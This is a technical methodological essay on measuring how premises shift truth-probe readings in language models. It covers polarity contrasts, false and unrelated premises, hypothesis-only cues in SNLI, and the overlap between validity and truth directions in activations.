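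A shared shift isn't always an error, because a coherent reader who trusts the text can show one too. That reader's shift is (½ − π)(a − b), which was −0.27 in the bottom row of the earlier table. Its magnitude can't exceed half the contrast, because π lies between 0 and 1. On SNLI, the shared shift of 0.34 is more than four times the limit of 0.08. The implied π would be −0.26 / 0.16, or about −1.6, which isn't a valid probability.

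The rule that a statement and its denial can't both make a hypothesis more probable is also part of confirmation theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates it with a case that the psychologist Robyn Dawes discussed. A psychiatrist takes a child's report of abuse as evidence of a suspect's guilt, but would have taken the lack of a report the same way. The probability of guilt could be above 0.5 in either case, so to detect this mistake the experimenter has to compare the readings after both premises with the baseline, not just check whether each is above 0.5.

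A coherent reader could still raise their belief after either premise if even a denied description suggests what the picture shows. The rule applies strictly to a baseline that includes the description but no verdict on whether it is correct. An experimenter could measure this baseline by writing "Someone suggested this description of picture A" before the quoted sentence and leaving out the verdict. If the reading then rose to about 0.85, between 0.77 and 0.93, the shift common to both premises would come from mentioning the description.

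The contradicted hypotheses have readings of 0.06 and 0.22, which give a shared shift of −0.37 from the same baseline and a contrast of −0.16. The entailed hypotheses shift by a similar amount in the opposite direction, so most of the shared shift must depend on how the description relates to the hypothesis.

A small contrast can therefore mean that the premises had almost no effect, or that they had a large effect that was nearly the same whether they were affirmed or negated. Reporting the shared shift alongside the contrast distinguishes these cases. It also helps to compute both for each item before averaging, because large positive and negative contrasts can cancel out across a dataset.

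### Prompts with both polarities

When a prompt has several premises, comparing a version that affirms them all with one that denies them all doesn't show which premise mattered or how they work together. Two of Christensen's examples illustrate this limitation. In the first, the hypothesis is that a die shows six, and the premises are that the number is a multiple of two and that it is a multiple of three. In the second, the hypothesis is that deer live in a wood, and the premises are that there are deer droppings at one place and a shed antler at another. Before looking, the agent gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and thinks each sign is very unlikely to be at the exact place named.

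These are the probabilities that a coherent reader would give each hypothesis after accepting the text:

| First premise | Second premise | The die shows six | Deer live in the wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| affirmed | affirmed | 1 | about 1 |
| affirmed | negated | 0 | about 1 |
| negated | affirmed | 0 | about 1 |
| negated | negated | 0 | about 0.5 |

Contexts with both premises affirmed or both negated cover only the top and bottom rows. The contrast between these rows is 1 for the die and about 0.5 for the deer, but it doesn't show that the die hypothesis needs both premises while either sign is enough for the deer.

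With all four contexts, an experimenter can calculate the contrast for one premise while keeping the other fixed. For the die, the contrast for "multiple of three" is 1 if the text affirms "multiple of two" and 0 if the text denies it. For the deer, the contrast for the antler is close to 0 if the text affirms the droppings and about 0.5 if the text denies them.

Christensen treats this dependence as a limitation of his measure. Once the agent has found the droppings, the antler barely supports the hypothesis by his measure, although it seems as good a sign of deer as before. A small contrast for one premise may therefore mean only that another premise already strongly supports the hypothesis.

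The New York item has some of this redundancy, because either the winter premise or the hemisphere premise, with a little astronomy, is enough to choose December over June. But affirming the hemisphere premise and denying the winter premise describes a northern city whose winter doesn't include December, which conflicts with the astronomy needed to answer the question. Items whose premises can be true or false independently would be easier to interpret.

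Mixed prompts can also test whether the model connects each denial to the right premise. If one premise matters much more than the other, denying it should change the reading more. But if denying either one has the same effect, the model may represent that something is incorrect without representing which premise it is. Experimenters should also vary the order of the premises, because the last one may have more influence. Testing every combination takes four contexts for two premises and eight for three, which is practical for most EntailmentBank items.

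### Comparing the measures

The last column of this table lists what each measure removes or fails to show. In the middle column, "response to the denial" means the difference that results from changing "correct" to "incorrect".

| Measure | Readings needed | What it detects | What cancels or stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise effect | baseline, affirmed | what adding the premise does to the reading | support from a premise the model already believes; whether the effect depends on the word "correct" |
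| Negated-premise effect | baseline, negated | what adding the denial does to the reading | support from a premise the model already doubts; whether a small effect means that the model ignored the denial |
| Signed average of the two effects | baseline, affirmed, negated | the shared shift | the response to the denial cancels |
| Average absolute effect | baseline, affirmed, negated | any change after either premise | nothing cancels, including random changes; the direction stays hidden |
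| Contrast | affirmed, negated | the response to the denial | the baseline and the shared shift cancel, including effects of matching words that are the same for both polarities |

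## True premises against false premises

The premises in EntailmentBank are true statements of school science, so calling one "correct" is true and calling it "incorrect" is false. Swapping "correct" for "incorrect" therefore changes both the polarity and the truth of the whole line, and the affirmed-negated contrast can't show which of the two changed the measurement.

The word "incorrect" and the falsehood of the premise could each, on its own, produce the fall from 0.92 to 0.60 that Schouten and colleagues found for entailed hypotheses with logistic regression. A model that accepts what the text says would respond to the word "incorrect" whether the premise was true or false. A model that becomes less sure of everything after reading a falsehood would respond to a false premise even if it had no bearing on the hypothesis.

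### Crossing content with polarity

To separate polarity from truth, an experimenter also needs premises with false content, and has to call each of them correct in one prompt and incorrect in another. Schouten and colleagues didn't do this, but the New York item shows how it would work. Swapping December for June gives a false premise:

| Premise content | Called "correct" | Called "incorrect" |
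|---|---|---|
| True: "December is during the winter for New York" | the line is true | the line is false |
| False: "June is during the winter for New York" | the line is false | the line is true |

In the top row, the hypothesis is that New York's days are shortest in December, and in the bottom row, that they are shortest in June, so the content supports the hypothesis in all four cells. EntailmentBank covers only the top row, where every change in a line's polarity also changes its truth. In the bottom row, polarity and truth change in opposite directions.

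The swap makes the hypothesis false as well, so each reading needs its own baseline. An experimenter could keep the December hypothesis by using false content that supports it, such as "New York has daylight in every month except December", but one of the four cells would then be nearly useless, because denying that sentence gives almost no evidence about when the days are shortest.

### What each kind of belief predicts

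With π, a and b defined as before, a measure of prior belief should equal P(H) in every cell. A measure of conditional belief should equal a after "correct" and b after "incorrect", and a measure of marginal belief should equal πa + (1 − π)b after either word.

Suppose that a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, and that the model is 80 per cent sure that December is in New York's winter and 20 per cent sure that June is. Suppose also that it doesn't use the season when it reads the hypothesis alone, which gives baselines of 0.60 for December and 0.40 for June. The predictions, with the change from the baseline in brackets, are:

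| Premise line | Truth of the line | Prior belief | Conditional belief | Marginal belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December in winter, "correct" | true | 0.60 (0) | 0.90 (+0.30) | 0.74 (+0.14) |
| December in winter, "incorrect" | false | 0.60 (0) | 0.10 (−0.50) | 0.74 (+0.14) |
| June in winter, "correct" | false | 0.40 (0) | 0.90 (+0.50) | 0.26 (−0.14) |
| June in winter, "incorrect" | true | 0.40 (0) | 0.10 (−0.30) | 0.26 (−0.14) |

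Conditional and marginal belief move in the same direction after a true line, ending up 0.16 apart, but in opposite directions after a false line, ending up 0.64 apart. In general, the gap is (1 − π)(a − b) after "correct" and π(a − b) after "incorrect", so it is large when the line conflicts with what the model already believes. An affirmed true premise, the usual choice, is one of the cases where the two kinds of belief are hardest to tell apart.

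If a model had already used the season, its prior and marginal beliefs would again be the same, but the design would still separate both from trust in the text.

### Why the affirmed false premise is the most informative

By this arithmetic, denying a true premise is as good a test as affirming a false one. Affirming a false premise works better in practice because the model doesn't have to process a denial. A high reading after a denied true premise is ambiguous, because the model may have failed to apply the denial to the hypothesis. If the June reading falls after the premise "June is during the winter for New York" is affirmed, a missed denial can't be the cause, because there was no denial. Word matching can't be the cause either, because it would raise the reading. Stored knowledge is then the most likely cause.

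A rise is harder to interpret because it could occur if the model treats the text as true or if the probe responds only to the match between the premise and the hypothesis. Denying the same false premise separates these explanations. The value should fall by 0.30 if the model treats the text as true, but rise again if the probe responds only to the match.

A small rise could also come from a general loss of confidence. If a falsehood made the model less sure of everything, the June reading would move from 0.40 towards 0.50 but not past it, whereas full trust in the premise takes it to 0.90. The premise about daylight in every month except December helps distinguish these explanations. Its hypothesis is true, so trust should raise the reading and a loss of confidence should lower it.

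The reading can also show how far the model trusts the text. If an assertion changes the model's belief in the content from π to π′, the reading becomes π′a + (1 − π′)b, which gives

π′ = (reading − b) / (a − b)

A June reading of 0.50 would mean the assertion had raised the belief that June is in winter from 0.2 to 0.5. This estimate is only as accurate as the values of a and b, which are easiest to determine when an item offers two answers and the premise settles which is right.

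### False in the world or disbelieved by the model

The predictions for marginal belief depend on what the model believes, which may differ from the answer key. If the model believes a false premise, relying on its own view raises the reading instead of lowering it. Suppose the reading falls by 0.14 for the 70 per cent of false premises that the model disbelieves and rises by 0.14 for the 30 per cent that it believes. The average change is then −0.06, and an experimenter could mistake a model that relies on its own knowledge for one that ignores the premises.

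An experimenter therefore needs an answer key to establish that a premise is false and a test to establish that the model disbelieves it. One such test presents each premise alone, asks the model whether it is true, and takes the probe's reading. The experimenter then keeps only the false premises for which both the model's answer and the probe's reading indicate "false". Using both checks avoids relying entirely on the probe, which would otherwise be used both to select the premises and to measure their effect.

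Lampinen and colleagues ran a check of this kind before measuring how conversations change a model's representations. Without any conversation, Qwen3 14B answered only 52.2 per cent of their yes/no questions about AI consciousness correctly, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They left this model out of the later experiments because they had no reliable starting point for measuring a change.

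SNLI can't supply the bottom row of the design. An experimenter could make its true descriptions false by pairing them with other pictures, but the model never sees the pictures, so it has no more reason to doubt a mismatched description than an original one. Its belief in both is very low, and the predictions for true and false content are the same. Affirming an SNLI description measures how far the text moves the reading when no stored knowledge contradicts it.

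### Contexts that conflict with stored knowledge

The closest evidence on premises that a model disbelieves comes from *How Context Shapes Truth*, which tests the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B, Qwen3 4B and SmolLM3 3B. Each statement appears in four prompts, which tell the model to either support or refute it, with or without a context. The study defines a statement's "truth vector" as the difference between the activations for its true and false completions, taken at the last token of the prompt.

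Besides the angle between the vectors with context (v_c) and without it (v_nc), the study measures their relative length:

relative length = ‖v_c‖² / ‖v_nc‖²

A value above 1 means context moves the true and false completions further apart. The formula squares the lengths, so a value of 1.20 corresponds to a vector about 10 per cent longer.

The angle stays near 90 degrees, drops, and then levels off or rises, but the layers where these changes happen differ between models. The drop begins around layer 9 in Llama and Mistral. In the two smaller models, it begins around layers 14 to 16, and the angle is smallest between layers 20 and 25. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the late rise appears with political fact-checks and with contexts that conflict with stored knowledge.

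Those conflicting contexts come from ConflictQA, which here provides 1,244 claims with two contexts each, one agreeing with stored knowledge and one contradicting it. Although the conflicting contexts turned the vector more, the relative lengths in the final layer show a different pattern:

| Model | Conflicting context | Agreeing context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.98 | 1.02 |
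| Qwen3 4B | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 1.26 | 1.16 |

*How Context Shapes Truth* reports in its abstract that geometric changes are larger after conflicting context. This is right for direction, but in three of the four models the agreeing context gave the longer vector.

A turn of this kind would affect a probe with a fixed direction. If a probe's direction lies along the vector without context, it detects only the part of the new vector that lies along the old one. Relative to the old separation, that part is the ratio of the lengths times the cosine of the angle. With Llama's lengths and invented angles of 45 degrees for agreeing contexts and 60 degrees for conflicting ones, this gives

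- agreeing: 1.16 × 0.71 = 0.82
- conflicting: 1.10 × 0.50 = 0.55

The probe's readings would be closer to 0.5 after the conflicting context, even though the true and false completions had moved further apart. An experimenter who used a no-premise probe might wrongly conclude that the model had resisted a false premise. Fitting a second probe on hypotheses that follow premises would help detect this.

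A more basic problem with reading the angle as a change in how the model represents truth is that the angle doesn't depend on which statements are labeled true. A statement's label is the same with and without context, so swapping it would reverse both vectors and leave the angle and the relative length unchanged. Both measures would be the same even if every label in the dataset were wrong. They compare prompts that tell the model to support a statement with prompts that tell it to refute the statement, and they may mostly reflect that instruction. The study also trains linear probes on the labels, and these can predict truth from the activations, but they don't show that the angle measures it.

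The study kept only statements for which the model followed all four instructions, so the completions don't show which side the model would have taken without them. The lengths in the table come from the final layer, which mainly serves to predict the next token. The evidence is also correlational, because the study never changed a vector to test the effect on the output. It found only weak correlations between the angle and the output probabilities.

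The contexts come from a part of ConflictQA that its makers generated with GPT-4, and nobody checked whether the four tested models held the beliefs that the conflicting contexts contradict. A conflicting context can also be true, because the belief it contradicts may be mistaken. The conflicting contexts are also longer, averaging 82 words against 51, although in Llama and Mistral they turned the vector more than random text of the same length did.

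### False premises unrelated to the hypothesis

Whether a text affirms or denies that Paris is in Japan should logically have no effect on the reading for a statement about day length in New York, but *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* gives a reason to expect one. If true statements in the training text tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, then a falsehood is evidence that the next statement will also be false.

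The study's toy model learns from examples that contain two facts each. With probability ρ both facts are right, and otherwise a random answer replaces each of them. A model that works out from the first fact which kind of example it is reading can predict the second one better. When there are many possible answers, this reduces its average prediction loss by

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and only 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99. Even at 0.99, small models learned to separate true from false examples along a line. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and the separation appeared after about 7,500.

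The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance predicts (0.09 per cent of pairs against 0.044 per cent). However, an event gets this label when the article presents it as definitely not having happened, so a true report that nobody resigned would contain a "certainly false" event.

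The study then tested Llama 3 8B on sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding a vector that pointed from false towards true sentences in layer 11 tended to raise the probability again, which suggests that the truth direction is partly responsible for the effect. If the same happens in premise experiments, an unrelated false premise should pull readings towards 0.5, lowering those of true hypotheses and raising those of false ones.

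But the false sentences had the same form as the sentence the model had to complete, so the model may just have continued a pattern of naming wrong languages. A false premise about Paris sets up no such pattern for a hypothesis about day length. The experiment also measured the model's output, not a probe's reading.

Lampinen and colleagues replayed conversations to Gemma 3 27B, and their results suggest that falsehoods on one subject can have almost no effect on how the model handles others. After the conversation about chakras, the model answered none of the questions about chakras correctly, down from 77.8 per cent without a conversation. It still answered 95.0 per cent of general factual questions correctly, compared with 99.0 per cent before, and the probe readings for such questions also stayed steady. An unrelated false premise should therefore have little effect.

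The "opposite day" prompt had the reverse result. Accuracy on general questions fell to 11.8 per cent, even though the two false answers in the prompt were about unrelated topics, American companies and the size of the Earth. The prompt also included an instruction to answer falsely, and the separation between factual and non-factual answers had already weakened after that instruction alone. An unrelated falsehood may matter mainly when it indicates what kind of text will follow. A single false premise without such an instruction seems closer to the chakras conversation than to the opposite day prompt.

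Lampinen and colleagues also staged an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious. The readings switched back and forth as the model played each side. The researchers take this as a sign that the readings reflect the role the model is playing rather than a lasting change in what it believes. A false premise that a character asserts might therefore affect the readings differently from the same premise in a neutral frame.

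The unrelated readings are also more stable with some probes than with others. Lampinen and colleagues fitted CCS 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90 per cent of general questions correctly without a conversation. After a long conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance on the same kind of question. Model size may matter too, since the target questions showed little reliable change in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Neither result applies directly to the premise experiments, which used CCR probes and older Llama 2 models.

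The four-cell design could test these predictions on unrelated premises. An experimenter would put one of four lines before the December hypothesis, calling either "Paris is in France" or "Paris is in Japan" correct or incorrect. If the truth of the whole line matters, the reading should fall after the two false lines, which call the France sentence incorrect or the Japan sentence correct. If false content is enough, the reading should fall after both lines about Japan, including the true one that calls the sentence incorrect. The toy model doesn't predict which will happen, because its training data contain no denials.

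### Premises that are neither true nor false

Some premises are neither true nor false in the real world. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds. Fictional statements concern invented things that probably appear in a model's training data, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Synthetic statements use made-up names that can't have appeared in that data, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

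In a later version of the study, which covers 21 models, they placed such statements before true ones in a prompt and counted retractions, cases where a model stopped judging a true statement to be true. These are the median retraction rates for two of their three subjects:

| Statements in the prompt | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with names resembling real ones | 0.51 | 0.49 |
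| Synthetic, with names resembling fictional ones | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The synthetic statements were more disruptive than the fictional ones, although neither kind logically bears on where a real city is. Familiarity is one explanation. A model that recognises Bikini Bottom can treat the sentence as fiction, but it has stored nothing that marks Norminsk as unreal.

These rates probably overstate the effect of one premise, since even the smaller prompts that Dies and colleagues tried as a check used settings of 20 and 50. A retraction can also be a move from "true" to "neither", which is milder than a move to "false".

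In their probe experiments, they left the activations unchanged, relabelled the fictional or synthetic statements as true, and retrained the probe. The median retraction rate stayed below 0.08 for every subject. This shows that the fitted direction depends only slightly on how such statements are labelled in training, but it does not show how a reading changes when one of them comes before the hypothesis.

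Invented content could still be useful in a premise experiment if it bears on the hypothesis. An experimenter could assert "Norminsk is located in the southern hemisphere" and then probe "In Norminsk, days are shortest in June". The model has stored knowledge of how hemispheres affect day length but none of Norminsk, so the change in the reading would show how much effect a premise has when nothing contradicts it. Replacing Norminsk with New York in both sentences makes the premise false and contradicts the model's stored knowledge. If the reading then rises less, the difference estimates how much that knowledge weakens the premise's effect.

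## Entailing premises against contradicting premises

A premise's truth affects how far it should move a reading, but the direction depends on its relation to the hypothesis. For a reader who accepts the text, an entailing premise should raise the reading and a contradicting premise should lower it, even if the premise is false.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2005 proposal that a premise entails a hypothesis if and only if it makes the hypothesis more probable. Under that definition, any positive premise effect would mean that the model treats the premise as entailing the hypothesis. But a neutral premise, such as the one about December being colder than October, can also have a positive effect, so a positive effect shows only that the model treats the premise as support for the hypothesis.

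### Movement in the wrong direction

Suppose a dataset has four pairs with these invented premise effects:

| Relation | Premise effect | Movement in the expected direction | Sign violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| entails | +0.30 | +0.30 | 0 |
| entails | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| contradicts | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| contradicts | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0.15 |

The plain average of the premise effects is 0.025 because the effects of entailing and contradicting premises mostly cancel. Premise sensitivity is 0.20 because it also counts the two mistakes. Reversing the sign for contradicting premises, as in the third column, gives an average of 0.075, which better measures how well the readings follow the relation.

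The last column is the separate score for wrong-way effects mentioned earlier, which comes from the April 2024 version of the paper by Schouten and colleagues:

- if the premise entails the hypothesis: SV = max(−PE, 0)
- if the premise contradicts the hypothesis: SV = max(PE, 0)

They add these up over the dataset, which gives 0.25 in the example. The 2025 version of the paper has no such score, and the main results table in the 2024 version doesn't list it either. The published average readings are higher for entailed hypotheses than for contradicted ones, but they don't show how many individual hypotheses moved the wrong way.

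The total grows with the number of pairs and the scale of the probe, and it gives a perfect score of zero to a probe that never responds to premises. Dividing the total by the sum of the absolute premise effects corrects for number and scale, and leaves the score undefined for a probe that never responds. In the example, 0.25 / 0.80 means that 31 per cent of all movement was in the wrong direction. Random movement would give about 50 per cent.

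For any pair, the absolute premise effect equals the movement in the expected direction plus twice the sign violation. Readers can therefore calculate the average in the third column from the reported sensitivity and average violation, here 0.20 − 2 × 0.0625 = 0.075.

### Relation and truth coincide in EntailmentBank

Even if a probe's reading always moves in the right direction, that doesn't prove the model used the relation between premise and hypothesis. In EntailmentBank, the entailed hypotheses are the right answers and the contradicted ones are the wrong answers, so a probe that ignored the premises could still separate the two groups.

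The baselines estimated earlier from the E4 scores show roughly how much of the gap between the groups exists without the premises. For logistic regression trained with affirmed premises, the baselines are 0.64 and 0.36. Their difference of 0.28 is about a third of the 0.82 gap with the premises present. For logistic regression trained without premises, the baselines are about 0.64 and 0.37, and their difference of 0.27 is about half of the final gap of 0.54.

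Subtracting each hypothesis's baseline removes this initial advantage, but relevant text might still just make the model more confident in what it learned in training. The score for "December" would then rise and the score for "June" would fall, so every premise effect would have the expected sign.

### The six possible combinations

A premise can be true or false, it can entail or contradict the hypothesis, and the hypothesis can be true or false, which gives eight combinations. If the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true when entailed and false when contradicted, so only two combinations are possible. A false premise can entail or contradict both true and false hypotheses, which adds four more.

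Three premises about New York, each affirmed and paired with both answers, cover all six:

| Premise | Days are shortest in | Relation | If the model follows the relation | If it only grows surer of what it knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: "December is during the winter for New York" | December (true) | entails | rises | rises |
| True: the same | June (false) | contradicts | falls | falls |
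| False: "New York has daylight in every month except December" | December (true) | entails | rises | rises |
| False: the same | June (false) | contradicts | falls | falls |
| False: "June is during the winter for New York" | June (false) | entails | rises | falls |
| False: the same | December (true) | contradicts | falls | rises |

EntailmentBank covers only the top two rows, where both explanations predict the same result.

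The premise about daylight shows whether the premise's own truth matters, though it doesn't separate the explanations either. The hypotheses and relations are the same as in the top two rows, so if the readings move less, the model is probably giving a false premise less weight. The two premises should support their hypotheses about equally strongly, because a weaker connection would also make the readings move less.

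The two rows with the premise that June is in winter separate the explanations. The pairing with the June hypothesis is the most useful because a false premise entails a false hypothesis, so stored knowledge would lower the reading and the entailment would raise it. If the reading rises well past 0.5, neither stored knowledge nor a general loss of confidence can explain it. A fall in the December reading after the same premise is more ambiguous, because the model could be following the premise or becoming less sure of everything.

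This pairing also leaves more room for an effect. In EntailmentBank, the premises push each hypothesis in the direction it already leans. With the estimated baselines, an entailed hypothesis can rise by only 0.36 and a contradicted one can fall by only 0.36. A false hypothesis that starts at 0.36 can rise by 0.64 after an entailing premise, so lack of room wouldn't explain a small change.

The bottom four rows combine both relations with both truth values, all with false premises, so an experimenter can measure the influence of each separately. Suppose the readings are:

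| | Entailed | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| December (true) | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| June (false) | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Changing only the relation changes the reading by 0.40 in both rows, and changing only the hypothesis changes it by 0.30 in both columns. An experiment that covered only entailed truths and contradicted falsehoods would produce a gap of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, but researchers could not tell how much of it came from the relation.

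### SNLI and the cues in its hypotheses

SNLI avoids the problem of stored knowledge, but its hypotheses contain cues to their own labels. Poliak and colleagues trained a neural classifier to predict from the hypothesis alone whether it was entailed, neutral or contradicted. The classifier was correct for 69.0 per cent of SNLI's test hypotheses, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3 per cent.

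The cues come from how people wrote the sentences. Crowdworkers saw a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Poliak and colleagues counted how often each word appeared under each label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

All 52 uses of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88 per cent of the 108 uses of "sleeping". Most captions describe an activity, so workers could easily contradict them by writing that the person was asleep. Of the uses of "instrument", 90 per cent were in entailed hypotheses. Workers probably found it easy to write something that had to be true by replacing a specific word such as "guitar" with a general one.

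Poliak and colleagues distinguish such quirks from real knowledge of the world. In another dataset, their classifier correctly guessed that experts are sentient and that a campaign isn't, which they don't consider strictly wrong. Prior knowledge in EntailmentBank is also real knowledge of the world, so a probe that uses it is still tracking truth, unlike a probe that responds to "sleeping" in SNLI.

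These cues are most likely to affect no-premise probes. A probe that detected only the cues should give a hypothesis about the same reading with or without a premise, since the hypothesis's wording doesn't change. CCR fits this pattern. After affirmed premises, it gives readings of 0.52 for entailed hypotheses and 0.49 for contradicted ones. In the 2024 version of the paper, a similar CCR probe still classified 63 per cent of hypotheses correctly, which Schouten and colleagues attribute to the cues.

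The logistic regression readings of 0.67 and 0.32 were taken after a premise. They don't measure how much the premise changed the reading, so they may not show that logistic regression found more than cues. If the cues alone produced readings of 0.60 and 0.40, the premises would have added only 0.07 and subtracted 0.08. The pooled baseline can't rule this out, and working back from the error scores doesn't help, since no baseline is consistent with both E3 and E4.

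The readings after negated premises, 0.75 and 0.24, suggest that any description of the picture, affirmed or denied, may also make the probe respond more strongly to the cues. Readings would then rise for entailed hypotheses and fall for contradicted ones, even if the model did not compare the hypotheses with the description.

A better test would give the same hypothesis both kinds of premise. For "The children are wet", one prompt could describe four children playing in water and another could describe four completely dry children in a classroom. The measure would be

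p(h; entailing premise) − p(h; contradicting premise)

The hypothesis is identical in both prompts, so subtracting one reading from the other cancels the baseline and any constant contribution from the hypothesis's wording. If premises merely amplified the cues in that wording, both readings would shift in the same direction. SNLI's workers wrote several hypotheses for each premise, so an experimenter would have to write a second premise for each hypothesis and check it for cues of its own.

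On EntailmentBank, the same comparison requires a false premise, because no true premise contradicts a true hypothesis. In SNLI, neither description conflicts with stored knowledge, so the dataset is well suited to studying the relation between premise and hypothesis once the cues are controlled for.

### When validity and truth share a direction

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) give the most direct evidence on whether models tell apart what follows from an argument's premises and what is true, in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They used 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about how categories overlap. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and they call it plausible if its conclusion is true in the real world. Half of the syllogisms were plausible.

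One valid argument with a false conclusion is "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats." Such an argument always has at least one false premise, so this group consists of false premises that together entail a false hypothesis. EntailmentBank lacks this combination.

Ten instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to classify each argument as valid or invalid. For Qwen2.5 32B, answering without any reasoning steps, the accuracies in per cent were:

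| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 60.9 |
| Invalid | 67.5 | 98.0 |

The model often rejected valid arguments because their conclusions were false and accepted invalid ones because their conclusions were true. Bertolazzi and colleagues measure this bias, the content effect, by averaging the differences within the two rows:

½[(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] = 0.348

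A content effect of 1 means judgments of validity depend entirely on the truth of the conclusion, and 0 means they don't depend on it. Qwen3 14B scored 0.213, and all ten models scored above zero. When the models reasoned step by step first, the effect fell below 0.10 for Qwen2.5 32B and below 0.02 for Qwen3 14B.

To find the cause, they computed a direction for validity and another for truth. Each direction is the difference between the average activations of two groups, as in mass-mean probing, except that the model's own answers define the groups instead of the correct ones. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the two main models, the similarity between validity and truth was 0.48 to 0.64. The similarity between validity and two control concepts, harmlessness and whether one category includes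 another, was between −0.17 and 0.13.

They tested whether the overlap affects the answers by adding or subtracting one task's direction while the model performed the other task. In some late layers, the truth direction reversed most judgments of validity, and the validity direction reversed most judgments of truth. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where this reversed more than 75 per cent of the answers. In the tenth, Qwen3 4B, it reversed at most about 50 per cent.

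Models and prompts with more overlap also had larger content effects. A regression over 57 combinations of model and prompt gave a slope of 0.557, so a cosine 0.1 higher went with a content effect about 0.06 higher. The slope is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.10 to 1.01. Overlap can't fully explain the content effect, because step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the effect without significantly changing the overlap.

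In a final test, they subtracted the average activation in the truth task from the average in the validity task and added 1.5 times the result to the model's activations. In Qwen2.5 32B, this cut the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 and left accuracy about the same, at 82 per cent. They chose the layer by how well the change worked there, so the improvement may be smaller on new arguments.

### Consequences for the premise effect

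If the truth and validity directions overlap in the same way in a premise experiment, a reading can rise because the hypothesis follows from the premise, even if the model doesn't represent the hypothesis as true. Suppose the truth direction has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with the validity direction, and a premise moves the activation by 2 along the validity direction only. The dot product with the truth direction then increases by 1.2, which raises a reading of 0.50 to 0.77, a premise effect of 0.27.

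Conversely, if an experimenter uses a probe to detect whether one sentence follows from another, a true hypothesis could look entailed just because it is true. An experimenter can't detect either mistake with EntailmentBank, because its entailed hypotheses are always the true ones.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from training text, in which most valid arguments also have true premises. A model would then see few valid arguments with false premises and learn to treat "valid" and "true" as nearly the same. They didn't test this, but if they're right, models' training text has the same shortage of valid arguments with false premises as EntailmentBank.

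These findings apply to premise effects only within limits. Many of the invalid arguments have premises that are neutral to the conclusion, so the validity direction doesn't separate entailment from contradiction. Bertolazzi and colleagues also measured the overlap only in late layers, where steering worked well. The logistic-regression probes for Llama 2 7B on EntailmentBank come from layers 16 and 18 of 32, where the overlap could be smaller.

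Some of the overlap may also reflect the answers the model was about to give. "Valid" and "true" both express approval, and the activations came from the last token before the answer. The harmlessness control makes this less likely, since "harmless" also expresses approval, but it doesn't rule it out. Measuring the same directions in the middle layers, with prompts that end in "correct" and "incorrect" for both tasks, would show how much of the overlap matters for premise experiments.

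### A separate probe for the relation

Schouten and colleagues suggest building a probe for the relation between two sentences in future work. This probe, together with truth readings for the premise and the hypothesis, would give probabilities for all three variables in the experiment. They want to know whether a model's inconsistencies arise because it represents part of the context as false, because it misjudges how the context relates to the hypothesis, or both.

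For an affirmed premise that entails the hypothesis, the three readings could separate several failures:

| Premise reading | Relation reading | Hypothesis reading | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | entails | stays at the baseline | the model doesn't accept the premise |
| high | neutral | stays at the baseline | the model misses the relation |
| high | entails | stays at the baseline | the model doesn't combine the premise with the relation |
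| low | entails | rises | the hypothesis reading follows the relation even without belief in the premise |

The premise effect alone would be zero in the first three rows. The bottom row would look like a success, but one would expect the same result if the truth probe were partly detecting validity.

Three readings also allow a test of coherence that needs no answer key. If Q entails H, then H can't be less probable than Q, and if Q contradicts H, the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. When the relation itself is uncertain, the limits become

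- P(H) ≥ P(Q) + P(entails) − 1
- P(H) ≤ 2 − P(Q) − P(contradicts)

If the premise reading is 0.9 and the probability of entailment is 0.8, the hypothesis reading should be at least 0.7. If the probability of contradiction is 0.8 instead, the hypothesis reading should be at most 0.3. These bounds apply only if all the readings come from the same prompt and are calibrated as probabilities. Rescaling the probes to equal variance, as Schouten and colleagues do, makes methods comparable but doesn't guarantee calibration.

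The main difficulty is that "entailed" and "true" can label exactly the same hypotheses in the training data. They do on EntailmentBank with affirmed premises, so fitting a relation probe to those activations with logistic regression would produce the same direction as the truth probe. SNLI has the same problem if the experimenter leaves out its neutral pairs, because its hypotheses count as true when the description entails them.

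The training set therefore needs false hypotheses that follow from their premises and true hypotheses that their premises contradict. The syllogisms supply the first kind, and false premises written for EntailmentBank's questions, like the one about June, could supply both. The training set also needs neutral pairs, because without them the probe would have to classify every premise as either entailing or contradicting its hypothesis.

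Changing a premise's polarity, by calling it incorrect instead of correct, is a useful check on the finished probe because it doesn't change how the premise's content relates to the hypothesis. If the change alters the probe's reading of that relation, the probe is also picking up whether the model represents the premise as true.

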